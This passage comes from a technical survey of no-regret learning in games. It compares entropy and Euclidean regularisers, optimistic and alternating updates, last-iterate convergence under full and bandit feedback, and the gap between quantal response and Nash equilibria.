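This adds only one addition per action. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2019), in *Optimistic Regret Minimization for Extensive-Form Games via Dilated Distance-Generating Functions*, give a regret bound for the FTRL form of such updates, with any regulariser whose curvature is at least 1 in the chosen norm:

regret ≤ Δ/η + η Σₜ ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖² − (1/(4η)) Σₜ ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖²

Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest values of R. The middle term grows with the player's forecast errors, and the last term, which is subtracted, grows with the player's own movement. With entropy, the size of a movement is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, and the size of a forecast error is the largest error for any one action. With the Euclidean norm, both sizes are Euclidean lengths.

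In a matrix game, a player's payoffs change only when the opponent moves. Let ‖A‖ be the largest change in payoffs that one unit of movement can cause. When η = 1/(2‖A‖), each player's credit pays for the opponent's forecast errors, and adding the two regret bounds leaves

gap of the average strategies ≤ 4Δ‖A‖/T

The two regularisers give this formula very different constants:

| | Entropy | Squared Euclidean norm |
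|---|---|---|
| Range Δ | log n = 6.9 | about 1/2 |
| ‖A‖ | largest entry: 1 | spectral norm: about 63 |
| Step size | 0.5 | 0.008 |
| Bound on the gap | 27.6/T | 126/T |
| Rounds for a gap of 0.01 | about 2,800 | about 12,600 |

The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a large random matrix of this kind, it is close to 2√n, which is 63 here. Entropy's bound is smaller by a factor of 4.6, which matters far more than the 1% at stake in the subproblem. The theory therefore favours entropy for this game because of how entropy measures distance, not because its update has a formula.

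For some matrices, the Euclidean bound is smaller than the entropy bound. In the running example, with 3 and 1 on the diagonal, the largest entry and the spectral norm are both 3, so the entropy bound is 8.3/T and the Euclidean bound is 3/T. For a diagonal matrix with 1,000 diagonal entries, the largest of them 1, the entropy bound is 27.6/T and the Euclidean bound is 2/T.

The bounds are also loose. In the random game, two players who choose all their actions with equal probability already have a gap of about 0.2. The entropy bound falls below this only after about 140 rounds, and the Euclidean bound after about 630. Until a bound falls below 0.2, it doesn't guarantee that learning does any better than choosing actions with equal probability.

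### Experiments in matrix games and poker

Experiments on matrix games have often contradicted this ranking. Farina and colleagues cite two earlier sets of results in which the Euclidean regulariser often did much better than entropy. Chambolle and Pock found this in 2016 with the last iterate of an accelerated primal-dual method, and Kroer found it in 2019 with averages that give later rounds more weight.

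Gao and colleagues, in a revised version of Kroer's paper, tested six Euclidean algorithms on random matrix games of several sizes, with 2,000 rounds per run and 50 repetitions. They averaged the iterates with weight t^q on round t, so q = 0 gives the usual average. Their theorem multiplies the guaranteed gap by q + 1, which makes it three times larger for quadratic weights. In the tests, however, weights that increased with t reduced the gap by orders of magnitude, and the resulting averages also did better than the last iterate. Reweighting requires no extra payoff evaluations because it does not change the run.

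The main competing method in these tests was CFR+, a version of CFR that uses regret matching, resets every negative total regret to zero, and averages strategies with linear weights. Two Euclidean primal-dual methods outperformed it on the random matrix games.

They also beat it on a 2 × 2 game that Farina and colleagues had found to be hard for CFR+:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 5 | −1 |
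| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 |

At equilibrium the row player uses the first row with probability 1/7, and the column player uses the first column with probability 2/7. Farina and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of CFR+'s gap over its first 20,000 rounds and found that it shrank as T^(−0.74). At that rate, reducing the gap tenfold takes about 23 times as many rounds, compared with ten times as many at a rate of 1/T. CFR+'s proven rate is T^(−0.5), but in practice it often reaches 1/T or better. This game was the slowest case they knew of.

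Their optimistic methods, with the Euclidean regulariser, converged faster than 1/T on the same game. They also did best on Kuhn poker. Across these two small games, their final strategies had a gap up to 12 orders of magnitude smaller than that of CFR or CFR+.

The result reversed in Leduc poker, where CFR+ had the smaller gap. Leduc has two betting rounds and a ten-card deck with two copies of each card, which gives each player 390 decision points and 911 sequences. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern: their Euclidean method beat CFR+ on Kuhn but lost to it on Leduc. In both games, their method beat an older one that used dilated entropy and an elaborate step-size rule. The two methods also differed in algorithm and averaging, so we can learn little from that comparison about the regulariser alone.

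The weights in the dilated Euclidean regulariser may explain the loss on Leduc. To guarantee enough curvature, Farina and colleagues give each decision point a weight more than twice the total weight of the decisions that can follow any one action. In Kuhn poker the first player's opening decision has three times the weight of the decision after it, and in a deeper game the ratio between the first and last decisions is much larger. These weights slow learning at the game's early decisions, as the older weights for dilated entropy did. Farina and colleagues used step sizes of 0.1 in the 2 × 2 game, 2 in Kuhn and 200 in Leduc, so using these methods on a new game takes a lot of tuning.

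CFR+ also had higher total regret than optimistic FTRL in all three games, including Leduc. Farina and colleagues could not explain how it combined high regret with a small duality gap. Averaging may be part of the explanation, because the identity between total regret and the gap holds when all rounds have equal weight, and CFR+ gives later rounds more weight.

### Step sizes that adjust themselves

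Regret matching has no step size to tune. If all payoffs are multiplied by ten, the regrets grow tenfold too and the strategy does not change. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, argue that this family of rules is close to Euclidean gradient descent. If r is the vector of total regrets after negative entries become zero, one step is approximately

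xₜ₊₁ ≈ max(xₜ + (uₜ − ⟨uₜ, xₜ⟩)/‖r‖, 0)

where the maximum applies to each entry. The length of the regret vector thus acts as the inverse of the step size.

This view explains a weakness of predictive regret matching+ (PRM+), which adds a forecast to the regrets and is the best method on most benchmarks. In PRM+ the regret vector can shrink, which makes its steps longer. The player's strategy then becomes unstable, and the opponent's forecasts get worse. On one 3 × 3 game, PRM+ converges no faster than 1/√T.

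Zhang and colleagues fix this with a version called IREG-PRM+. When the player adds the forecast, the algorithm subtracts the same number from every entry of the vector, chosen to keep the vector's length unchanged. They find this number exactly, in linear time, by solving one equation in one unknown. The average strategies provably converge at rate 1/T, and the method matches or beats PRM+ on benchmark games. It also takes an extra-gradient step, in which the player evaluates payoffs at a trial strategy before choosing the real one. In a dense game this second evaluation takes far more computation than solving the equation, so a comparison by rounds understates how much computation the method needs relative to PRM+.

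Zhang and colleagues also gave optimistic gradient descent a step size that adapts to past forecast errors. The resulting method performed about as well as IREG-PRM+ on most of the benchmarks, and they believe it is the first gradient-descent method to come close to the best solvers for games played over several moves. Its update is an ordinary Euclidean projection, so much of regret matching's earlier advantage may have come from regret matching's automatic step size.

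### Games with many players

In general games, players with low regret approach only the set of coarse correlated equilibria, at a speed that depends on the largest regret of any player. With m players and n actions each, a stored table of one player's payoffs has n^m entries, or a million for three players with 100 actions each, so payoffs account for an even larger share of the computation in each round than in a matrix game.

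Optimism keeps the sum of the players' regrets bounded, but this does not bound each regret separately. One player's regret can be far below zero and hide another's large positive regret. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways:

| Method | Order of each player's regret | Order of work per update |
|---|---|---|
| MWU | √(T log n) | n |
| OMWU, 2021 proof | m log n log⁴ T | n |
| Log-regularised lifted FTRL, 2022 | m n log T | n log log T |
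| Cautious optimism with entropy, 2025 | m log² n log T | n log log T |
| OMWU, 2026 proof | √m log n log T | n |
| Multiplicatively optimistic regret matching, 2026 | √m log n | n |

The factor log log T is about 2.6 for a million rounds, so the differences in work per update are unimportant in a large game. The differences in regret can also be misleading. If constants are ignored, log⁴ T falls below √T only after about 200 billion rounds, and *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* describes the constants in the 2021 proof as extremely large.

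Cautious optimism makes a player learn more slowly when doing too well. It reduces the step size if the player's regret becomes very negative, then raises it again later. Lifted FTRL has a similar effect because it adds a variable to the strategy so that the regret in the proof can never be negative.

*Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) extends the method to a wide class of regularisers, and players can even use different ones in the same game. Entropy, a suitably tuned Tsallis entropy and a tuned ℓp norm all give regret of order m log² n log T, so entropy has no advantage over the other two here. The log barrier, which reproduces lifted FTRL, gives m n log T. With 1,000 actions, log² n is about 48, so the log barrier's bound is about 20 times larger, ignoring constants.

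Several 2026 results then improved the bounds. Ha (2026), in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, lowered the bound for ordinary OMWU to √m log n log T. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, gave a simpler proof with explicit constants. For three players with 1,000 actions and a million rounds, their regret bound is about 1.4 million, which is above the maximum possible regret of one million because payoffs in their setting differ by at most 1. Plain MWU guarantees a regret of at most about 1,900 in the same game.

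Ha later proved that OMWU with a suitable fixed step size keeps each player's regret below a constant at every horizon, but the proof does not give the constant's size. Dagan and colleagues asked whether it can be polynomial in the numbers of players and actions. In two-player games it can, with regret of order n log n. With three players, for every step size up to some fixed limit, there are games in which one player's regret eventually becomes exponential in the number of actions. They attribute this to forecasts based on the last round, which help when oscillations are slow but hurt when they are fast. A small oscillation that turns through an angle ω each round changes the growth of regret in proportion to 1/2 − cos ω, so it raises regret when its period is shorter than six rounds. They built a game in which two players fall into a four-round cycle that a third player keeps mispredicting.

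Other algorithms avoid this barrier. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses forecasts built from many past rounds and bounds regret at every horizon by a constant times (m + 1)²¹, with further logarithmic factors, where m is the number of players. For three players, (m + 1)²¹ alone is about four trillion. *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) reduces the dependence on m to m³. With three players, 1,000 actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its bound is about 130,000.

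Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, have a much smaller bound, and their rule needs only the previous round's payoffs:

regret ≤ 96√m (2 + log n)

In the same example this bound is about 1,480, which is better than MWU's guarantee once the run passes about 640,000 rounds. The rule is a form of regret matching. It multiplies each action's weight by a factor that depends on the forecast, rather than adding the forecast to the total regrets, and then divides by the sum of the weights. Each update takes time proportional to n, so the method with the best bound in the table is also among the fastest per round.

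### Taking turns

Players can also learn faster by updating one after the other. In alternating mirror descent, the row player updates against the column player's current strategy, and the column player then updates against the new row strategy. A round still takes two payoff evaluations, one for each player. CFR+ alternates in the same way.

Nan and Kroer (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent*, proved that under this method the players' total regret in a zero-sum game grows only as log T, so the gap of the average strategies shrinks as (log T)/T. Earlier proofs gave regret bounds of order T^(1/3) and T^(1/5). A computer has checked the new result in the proof language Lean.

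The proof tracks an energy-like quantity. For MWU, it is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of one player's scores, each score first multiplied by η, plus the same expression for the other player. If the players moved continuously, this energy would stay constant and total regret would remain bounded. When both players take finite steps simultaneously, convexity prevents the energy from falling. When they alternate, a corrected version of the energy stays almost constant. Each extra correction term reduces the error per round by a factor of four, so about log₂ T terms are enough for a run of T rounds.

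The theorem covers entropy and other regularisers whose slope becomes infinite at the edge of the strategy set. It does not cover the Euclidean norm, but Nan, Iyengar, Kroer and Das Gupta proved separately in 2026 that alternating projected gradient steps reach a gap of order 1/T in every matrix game. This makes the proven rate for the Euclidean norm slightly better than that for entropy.

The constants in the entropy result are too large for it to be useful in practice. For the random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, Nan and Kroer's bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after more than four trillion rounds. For a million-round run, it sets η at about one ten-millionth, so the strategies would hardly move.

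### Why theory and experiments disagree

Several causes could explain why the Euclidean norm does better in matrix games than its bound suggests. One is that a worst-case bound assumes the players move in the direction the matrix stretches most, which they may rarely do. This assumption raises the Euclidean bound more in the random game, where the spectral norm of 63 is the bound's only large constant.

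With the step sizes from the theory, entropy also changes small probabilities much more slowly than the Euclidean norm does. In the random game, entropy's step size is 0.5, but entropy scales each change by the action's current probability. An action with probability 0.001 and a payoff advantage of 0.1 gains about 0.00005 in one round. With the Euclidean norm and its step size of 0.008, the same action gains about 0.0008, or 16 times as much. Entropy is faster only when an action's probability is above about 0.016. Equilibrium strategies in large random games usually spread over hundreds of actions, so most of the actions they use have probabilities below that level. In poker, each decision has only two or three actions, so entropy's disadvantage should be much smaller.

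Averaging hides part of the difference between methods. If the first 100 of 2,000 rounds are poor, they make up 5% of an equally weighted average but only about 0.01% of a quadratically weighted one. With equal weights, a method that gets close to equilibrium quickly benefits little from its speed, because the early rounds still dominate the error of its average. The usual regret bounds apply to the equally weighted average.

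The choice of step size may explain more than either of these. A proof has to use a step size that is safe for every game, while experimenters tune it or let the algorithm adapt it. Zhang and colleagues note that a smoothed form of regret matching, which has the optimal 1/T guarantee, does worse in practice than the more aggressive versions. Their adaptive gradient method suggests that a good step-size rule can make up most of the difference in performance between Euclidean projection and the best poker solvers. An experiment could separate the effect of the regulariser from that of the step size by giving entropy a similar rule and testing both methods on the same games, with the same averaging, and measuring running time instead of rounds.

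## Which dynamics settle at equilibrium without averaging?

Most of the guarantees so far describe average strategies. A program that stores its probabilities in a table can average them with little computation, but programs for large games often represent a strategy as a neural network. Averaging the weights of several networks does not average their strategies, and Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) note in *The Harder Path* that it is unclear how to compute the average strategy. An average close to equilibrium is also of little use to a player who receives a payoff every round, because the strategy played in any one round may be far from equilibrium.

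### Why plain updates circle the equilibrium

In the running example, players who learn in small steps follow the same cycle as players who best respond. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that in continuous time this cycling never ends if the game has an interior equilibrium, meaning one in which both players use all their actions. Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, whichever regulariser each player uses.

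With entropy, the proof follows the distance KL(x*, x) + KL(y*, y) from the equilibrium (x*, y*) to the current strategies. Under the replicator equation its rate of change is

(xᵀAy − x*ᵀAy) + (xᵀAy* − xᵀAy) = xᵀAy* − x*ᵀAy = 0

The last two terms cancel because each player's equilibrium strategy makes the other indifferent between all actions, so both terms equal the value of the game. The players therefore never get closer to equilibrium. If a game has no interior equilibrium, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and then circle among the rest. They can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player always plays the same action.

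Finite steps make MWU and plain FTRL move away from equilibrium. With η = 0.1 and an even start in the running example, one round of MWU raises the distance from 0.2616 to 0.2641. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) cites proofs that MWU moves to the boundary of the simplex and fluctuates there, even when the equilibrium is interior. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues show in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) that plain FTRL moves away at a geometric rate while it remains within any fixed distance of the equilibrium.

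Optimism reverses the drift. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, study OMWU in games with a unique interior equilibrium. They prove that, for small enough steps, the distance falls every round by an amount between 1/20 and 5/4 of

η² × (variance of the row player's payoffs + variance of the column player's payoffs)

Each variance is taken across a player's actions, weighted by the player's current probabilities, so it is close to zero when the player puts almost all the probability on one action. OMWU can therefore almost stop making progress while still far from equilibrium.

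### A game that defeats optimistic MWU

Cai and colleagues turned this weakness into an impossibility result in their 2024 paper. Their game has two actions per player and a parameter δ between 0 and 1/2. Its entries are the row player's losses, so the row player wants small entries and the column player wants large ones:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 |

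Let p be the probability of the first row and q the probability of the first column. The first action's payoff advantage over the second is

for the row player: 1/2 − (1 + δ)q

for the column player: (1 + δ)p − 1

Both are zero at the only equilibrium, where p = 1/(1 + δ) and q = 1/(2(1 + δ)). For δ = 0.01, p is about 0.990 and q is about 0.495.

For the column player, the first column can fall behind by as much as 1 per round but can never gain more than δ. A column player who has moved away from it therefore needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ to come back.

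For δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, a calculation that treats play as nearly continuous gives the following path for OMWU:

| Round, about | p | q | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 130 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| 2,600 | almost exactly 1 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| 5,100 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

At first the column player abandons the first column, and the row player moves to the first row. The column player then drifts back toward the first column for about 2,500 rounds. The first row is the better choice throughout, so its lead in total payoffs keeps growing.

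By round 2,600 the column player has reached the equilibrium probability, and from then on the second row earns more. But the first row's accumulated payoff is still so far ahead that p barely moves. The column player overshoots for another 2,500 rounds, until the second row's higher payoffs have cancelled that lead. Then p falls, the column player abandons the first column again, and a slightly smaller cycle begins.

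The duality gap stays below about 0.01 for roughly 2,500 rounds and then rises to 0.42, so a player who watched only the gap during those rounds would wrongly conclude that learning had finished.

Cai and colleagues prove that this happens for every sufficiently small δ. With a constant step size η below a fixed limit, the duality gap exceeds a constant independent of δ at some round after a number of rounds proportional to 1/(ηδ). OMWU still converges in each of these games, but no bound on the last iterate's gap that depends only on the numbers of actions and on T can shrink to zero as T grows, because a game with small enough δ would violate it.

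OGDA's last iterate has a gap of order 1/√T, with a constant that is polynomial in the numbers of actions when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

In simulations with δ = 0.01, OGDA spiralled quickly into the equilibrium, while OMWU kept overshooting. OMWU's p came within e^(−50) (about 2 × 10^(−22)) of 1. Double precision would round p to exactly 1, so Cai and colleagues used 1,000 digits. Storing log-probabilities prevents this rounding but doesn't shorten the delay, which comes from the size of the lead.

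The result extends to larger games, because copying each action n times gives a 2n × 2n game in which OMWU follows the same path, with each action's probability split evenly among its copies.

### Old payoffs are the cause

It is tempting to blame entropy, since OMWU uses entropy and OGDA uses the Euclidean norm. But optimistic FTRL with the Euclidean norm fails on the same game. The same approximate calculation, again with δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, separates the two explanations:

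| Update | Round when q first returns to 0.495 | Highest q after that | Duality gap then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMWU | 2,600 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Optimistic FTRL, Euclidean norm | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| OGDA | 1,000 | 0.505 | 0.01 |

The last two updates use the same regulariser. Under FTRL, a lead of 10 in total payoffs is enough to keep p at 1, but the lead grows to about 250 while the column player drifts back. The lead then takes another thousand rounds to disappear.

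OGDA updates from the current strategy. Once p reaches 1, projection cuts off any further increase, so the row player keeps no record of how far ahead the first row is. As soon as the second row becomes better, p starts to fall. Cai and colleagues call this property forgetfulness.

Mirror descent with entropy, Tsallis entropy or the log barrier produces the same strategies as FTRL, so it does not forget in this way. The probability of the losing action never reaches zero, so it can keep shrinking as the lead grows. Under OMWU with η = 0.1, a probability of e^(−50) corresponds to a lead of 500. Cai and colleagues prove that optimistic FTRL fails with all four regularisers, so mirror descent with these three fails too. Euclidean mirror descent is the only standard update in their comparison that avoids this failure.

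Their explanation also fits the experience of people who write poker solvers. Regret matching corresponds to FTRL, while its variant with resets, used in CFR+, corresponds to online gradient descent. The two have similar regret guarantees, but the variant with resets performs much better in practice.

The theorem covers only constant step sizes. Cai and colleagues conjecture that decreasing steps would not help, since the players would take even longer to undo an old lead. In their simulations with adaptive steps, the cycles were smaller but each took more rounds. Adding a regulariser to the payoffs is another way to reduce the influence of old payoffs, though it moves the equilibrium.

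### Rates that depend on the game

Wei and colleagues proved in 2021 that, if the equilibrium is unique, OMWU converges at a linear rate, meaning that the distance to equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per round. The factor depends on the game, particularly on p_min, the smallest positive probability in the equilibrium. In the game above, p_min is about δ.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues sharpened the bound for interior equilibria. After t rounds, the KL distance is at most

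2 × (starting distance) × exp(−(η²σ²/20) · e^(−2Λ/p_min) · t)

Here σ measures how strongly payoffs respond to changes in strategy, and Λ is the cross-entropy between the equilibrium and the starting strategies. Λ equals 2 log 2 when two players each start by mixing evenly between two actions.

This guarantee is extremely weak even for easy games. In the running example, where p_min is 1/4, the theorem allows a step size of at most about 0.0015, and at that step size the bound shrinks by a factor of e only every 150 billion rounds. In practice a player could use η = 0.1, and near the equilibrium the distance to it would shrink by the same factor about every 180 rounds.

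The convergence rate can nevertheless depend exponentially on 1/p_min. For any horizon, Lazarsfeld and colleagues construct a 2 × 2 game in which the distance shrinks no faster than exp(−40η²e^(−1/p_min)t) up to that horizon. If p_min is 0.05, the factor e^(−1/p_min) is about two billionths. In the worst cases, both players use one action almost all the time at equilibrium.

Other results relax the assumption of a unique equilibrium. Orabona proves in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) that OMWU's strategies converge for any smooth payoff that is convex in one player's strategy and concave in the other's, if the step size is constant and small enough. The proof had to account for the fact that OMWU may slow down merely because it is near the boundary, whereas OGDA slows down only when it is approaching an equilibrium.

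The paper on harmonic games extends the linear rate to optimistic FTRL with entropy, Tsallis entropy or the log barrier, and to some games with more than two players. A game is harmonic if, at every combination of actions, a suitably weighted sum of what all players could gain by changing their actions is zero. Every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium is harmonic, including the game on which OMWU converges slowly. That slow convergence is consistent with a linear rate because the rate's constants depend on the game.

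### Best iterates and converted averages

OMWU passes close to equilibrium before it overshoots, so a player might do well to keep the best strategies seen so far. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) proves that in 2 × 2 games with an interior equilibrium, the smallest gap over T rounds of OMWU is at most of order T^(−1/6), whatever the game. Lazarsfeld and colleagues improve this to about T^(−1/2) and conjecture that the same rate holds in larger games.

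This answer is usable in self-play, because a program can compute the gap from the two payoff vectors that the players receive each round, Ay and −Aᵀx, alone. It can therefore save the best pair of strategies with little extra work. However, strategies with a small gap can still be far from the equilibrium. Lazarsfeld and colleagues also construct games in which every strategy pair up to a chosen round stays at a total variation distance of at least 1/3 from the equilibrium.

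Players who are paid every round care more about the average of the gaps over all rounds. For this quantity the choice of regulariser matters. With optimistic FTRL and a constant step size, some 2 × 2 games keep the average gap at least this large:

| Regulariser | Average gap over T rounds, order of the lower bound |
|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean norm | constant |
| Entropy | 1/log T |
| Tsallis entropy, β = 1/2 | T^(−1/3) |
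| Log barrier | T^(−1/2) |

All four bounds come from the game with parameter δ. With each regulariser, the gap stays large for a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ. The bounds differ because the time before these rounds begin differs. That time can be of order 1/δ with the Euclidean norm but as long as 1/δ² with the log barrier, and after a longer wait the rounds with a large gap count for less in the average. These are only lower bounds, so they do not prove that the log barrier performs better.

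Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, take a different approach and have the players play the averages. Each player runs an ordinary learning algorithm internally but plays the average of all the strategies it has proposed. The algorithm needs the payoffs it would have received against the opponent's proposed strategy, which nobody played. Because payoffs are linear, the player can recover them:

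uₜ = t·ūₜ − (u₁ + … + uₜ₋₁)

where ūₜ is the payoff vector the player observes in round t.

Suppose the column player's algorithm in the running example proposes 0.5 and then 0.45 for the first column. In the second round the column player plays their average, 0.475, and the row player observes a payoff of 1.425 for the first row. Doubling this and subtracting the first round's 1.5 gives 1.35, which is what the first row would have earned against 0.45.

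With OMWU as the inner algorithm, payoffs between 0 and 1, and η = 1/2, the strategies played in round T have a gap of at most 4(log n)/T. This bound holds in every round, so the players do not need to fix the length of the run in advance. Earlier methods also reached order 1/T, by adding a pull towards the starting point to optimistic gradient steps, but their bounds grew polynomially with n.

The conversion works only if all players use it and payoffs are linear in the opponents' strategies. It still computes averages, so it does not help with neural networks. OGDA converges more slowly but needs no averages.

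### When players see only their own payoffs

Under bandit feedback, convergence guarantees are weaker for the last iterate than for the average. Average strategies can reach a gap of order T^(−1/2), but Fiegel and colleagues prove in *The Harder Path* that if the players cannot see each other's actions, no algorithm can guarantee a root-mean-square gap of smaller order than T^(−1/4) for the strategies actually played.

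Their proof uses a game in which one player's good play prevents the other from learning. The entries are the row player's expected losses, and each observed loss is 0 or 1:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| **Row 2** | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The column player's equilibrium strategy is an even mix for every ε, but the row player's depends on ε. The row player uses the first row with probability 0.59 when ε = 0.05 and 0.43 when ε = −0.05. It therefore has to find out the sign of ε, and it loses an amount proportional to |ε| if it guesses wrong.

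If the column player uses the first column with probability 1/2 + d, the first row's expected loss is

1/2 + d/3 − 2dε

When the column player is at equilibrium (d = 0), the row player's losses don't depend on ε. The row player can therefore learn the sign of ε only while the column player is away from equilibrium, and the sum of (dε)² over all rounds must reach roughly a constant. If the column player's error d and the row player's error ε both shrink as T^(−a), this sum is of order T^(1−4a), so a can be at most 1/4.

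The rate can improve to T^(−1/3) when the gap is measured by its average instead of its root mean square, because the column player can then deviate widely in a few rounds. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives optimal rates of T^(−1/3) in expectation and T^(−1/4) with high probability.

Algorithms have approached these limits in stages. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the round counts compare only the exponents:

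| Method | Gap after T rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of a standard bandit algorithm | T^(−1/2) | 10⁴ | Not the strategies played |
| Mirror descent with entropy, 2023 | T^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ | Slow rate |
| Converted averages with OMWU, 2025 | T^(−1/5) | 10¹⁰ | Repeats each strategy many times |
| Explore or exploit, 2025 | T^(−1/4) | 10⁸ | Players share a random seed |
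| Regularised Exp3, 2025 | T^(−1/4) | 10⁸ | Holds only near a preset final round |
| Log-barrier mirror descent, 2026 | T^(−1/4) | 10⁸ | Unknown, probably large constants |

The two 2025 methods with the optimal exponent come from *The Harder Path*. In the first, the players use a shared random number to explore occasionally in the same rounds, and otherwise play the best averages found so far, so the method still relies on averaging. The second avoids averaging by adding entropy to the payoffs, but the players must set the entropy's weight based on the planned length of the run. When each player has two actions, the second method's proven bound reaches 0.01 only after about 250 billion rounds.

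Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, remove both restrictions, so the players need no shared seed or preset final round. Each player runs mirror descent with the log barrier and also adds the barrier to the payoffs. The step size shrinks as t^(−3/4) and the barrier's weight in the payoffs as t^(−1/4), apart from a logarithm. If both players use the algorithm with suitable parameters, then with high probability the gap is of order t^(−1/4), up to a logarithm, in every round.

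The log barrier helps here because its curvature offsets the large payoff estimates for rare actions, as in the bandit regret bounds. This keeps the noise in the estimates bounded in every round, whereas entropy bounds it only on average. The per-round bound allows a guarantee with high probability.

The forgetfulness theorem concerns constant steps and unaltered payoffs, so the algorithm does not contradict it. Fiegel and colleagues did not compute the constants in their bound. They expect the constants to be high in theory but conjecture that they would be reasonable in practice. They use a dilated log barrier to extend the method to games with several moves. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) obtains the same exponent for general convex strategy sets.

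The lower bound depends on the players not seeing each other's actions. If they do see them, and both keep using every action often enough, they can estimate each entry of the payoff matrix and play the equilibrium of the estimated game. *The Harder Path* points out that this would bring the gap down to about T^(−1/2), the same order as for averages. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) also reports faster last-iterate rates when players observe their opponents' actions. In self-play on one computer, a program can record both actions, so the slower T^(−1/4) rate matters mainly for players who are separate.

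## How far is a quantal response equilibrium from Nash?

Some methods that converge without averaging add a regulariser to the payoffs. If the temperature τ stays fixed, the players converge to an equilibrium of the regularised game, which is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) when the regulariser is entropy. At a low temperature, a player at a QRE can gain only a little in the original game by changing strategy, but the players' strategies can still be far from any Nash equilibrium. Outside zero-sum games, there may also be several QREs.

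### The τ log n bound

Fix the other players' strategies at the QRE. Let u be the payoffs of one player's actions and x the player's own QRE strategy. By definition, x maximises payoff plus τ times entropy, so for every other strategy z

⟨u, z⟩ + τH(z) ≤ ⟨u, x⟩ + τH(x)

Rearranging gives

⟨u, z⟩ − ⟨u, x⟩ ≤ τ(H(x) − H(z)) ≤ τH(x) ≤ τ log n

The left side is what the player would gain in the original game by switching to z. The second inequality holds because entropy is never negative, and the third because entropy is at most log n. So no player can gain more than τ times the entropy of its own strategy by switching.

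The proof works for any number of players and does not need a zero-sum game. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) puts the result in its usual form: a QRE is an ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain more than ε, whenever ε is at least τ log n for the player with the most actions. In a two-player zero-sum game with M rows and N columns, adding the two players' gains bounds the duality gap:

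gap ≤ τ(log M + log N)

With 1,000 actions each, a temperature of about 0.0007 guarantees a gap of 0.01.

A similar guarantee holds near a QRE. If no player can gain more than ε in the altered game, the same steps show that no player can gain more than ε + τ log n in the original. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (Gemp, Marris and Piliouras, 2023) relies on a bound of this kind. Its error measure works only for equilibria in which every action has positive probability, so it adds entropy to ensure that all equilibria meet this condition and accepts the extra τ log n error. For games with several stages and many players, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) splits the error into the gain available in the altered game, a term for the distance from the QRE, and an entropy term.

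The bound also applies to structured strategy sets. Dilated entropy with equal weights has a range of length log N, where N is now the number of pure strategies, so the gain is at most τ log N. The first player in Kuhn poker has 27 pure strategies, so the bound is about 3.3τ. With a 13-card deck, it is about 14.3τ.

### The exact gain

The bound replaces the player's actual entropy with the largest possible value, and it ignores how good the best deviation really is. The logit formula gives the exact answer. At a QRE, each payoff uᵢ equals τ log xᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every action, so the action with the highest payoff is also the most probable one. Subtracting the player's average payoff from the best payoff removes the constant:

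gain = τ(log x_max − Σᵢ xᵢ log xᵢ) = τ(H(x) + log x_max)

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues derive this formula in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) and believe they are the first to measure the distance exactly. The distance is zero when x is uniform, because H(x) is then log n and log x_max is −log n. A uniform QRE is therefore a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the QRE is uniform at every temperature, so entropy causes no error. The distance also approaches zero as x approaches a pure strategy.

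The worst case lies in between, with one favoured action and the rest of the probability spread evenly over the others. The expression that Hussain and colleagues give for it simplifies to

largest possible gain = τW((n − 1)/e)

where W is the Lambert function: W(z) is the number w for which we^w = z.

| Actions n | log n | W((n − 1)/e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 4.42 |
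| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

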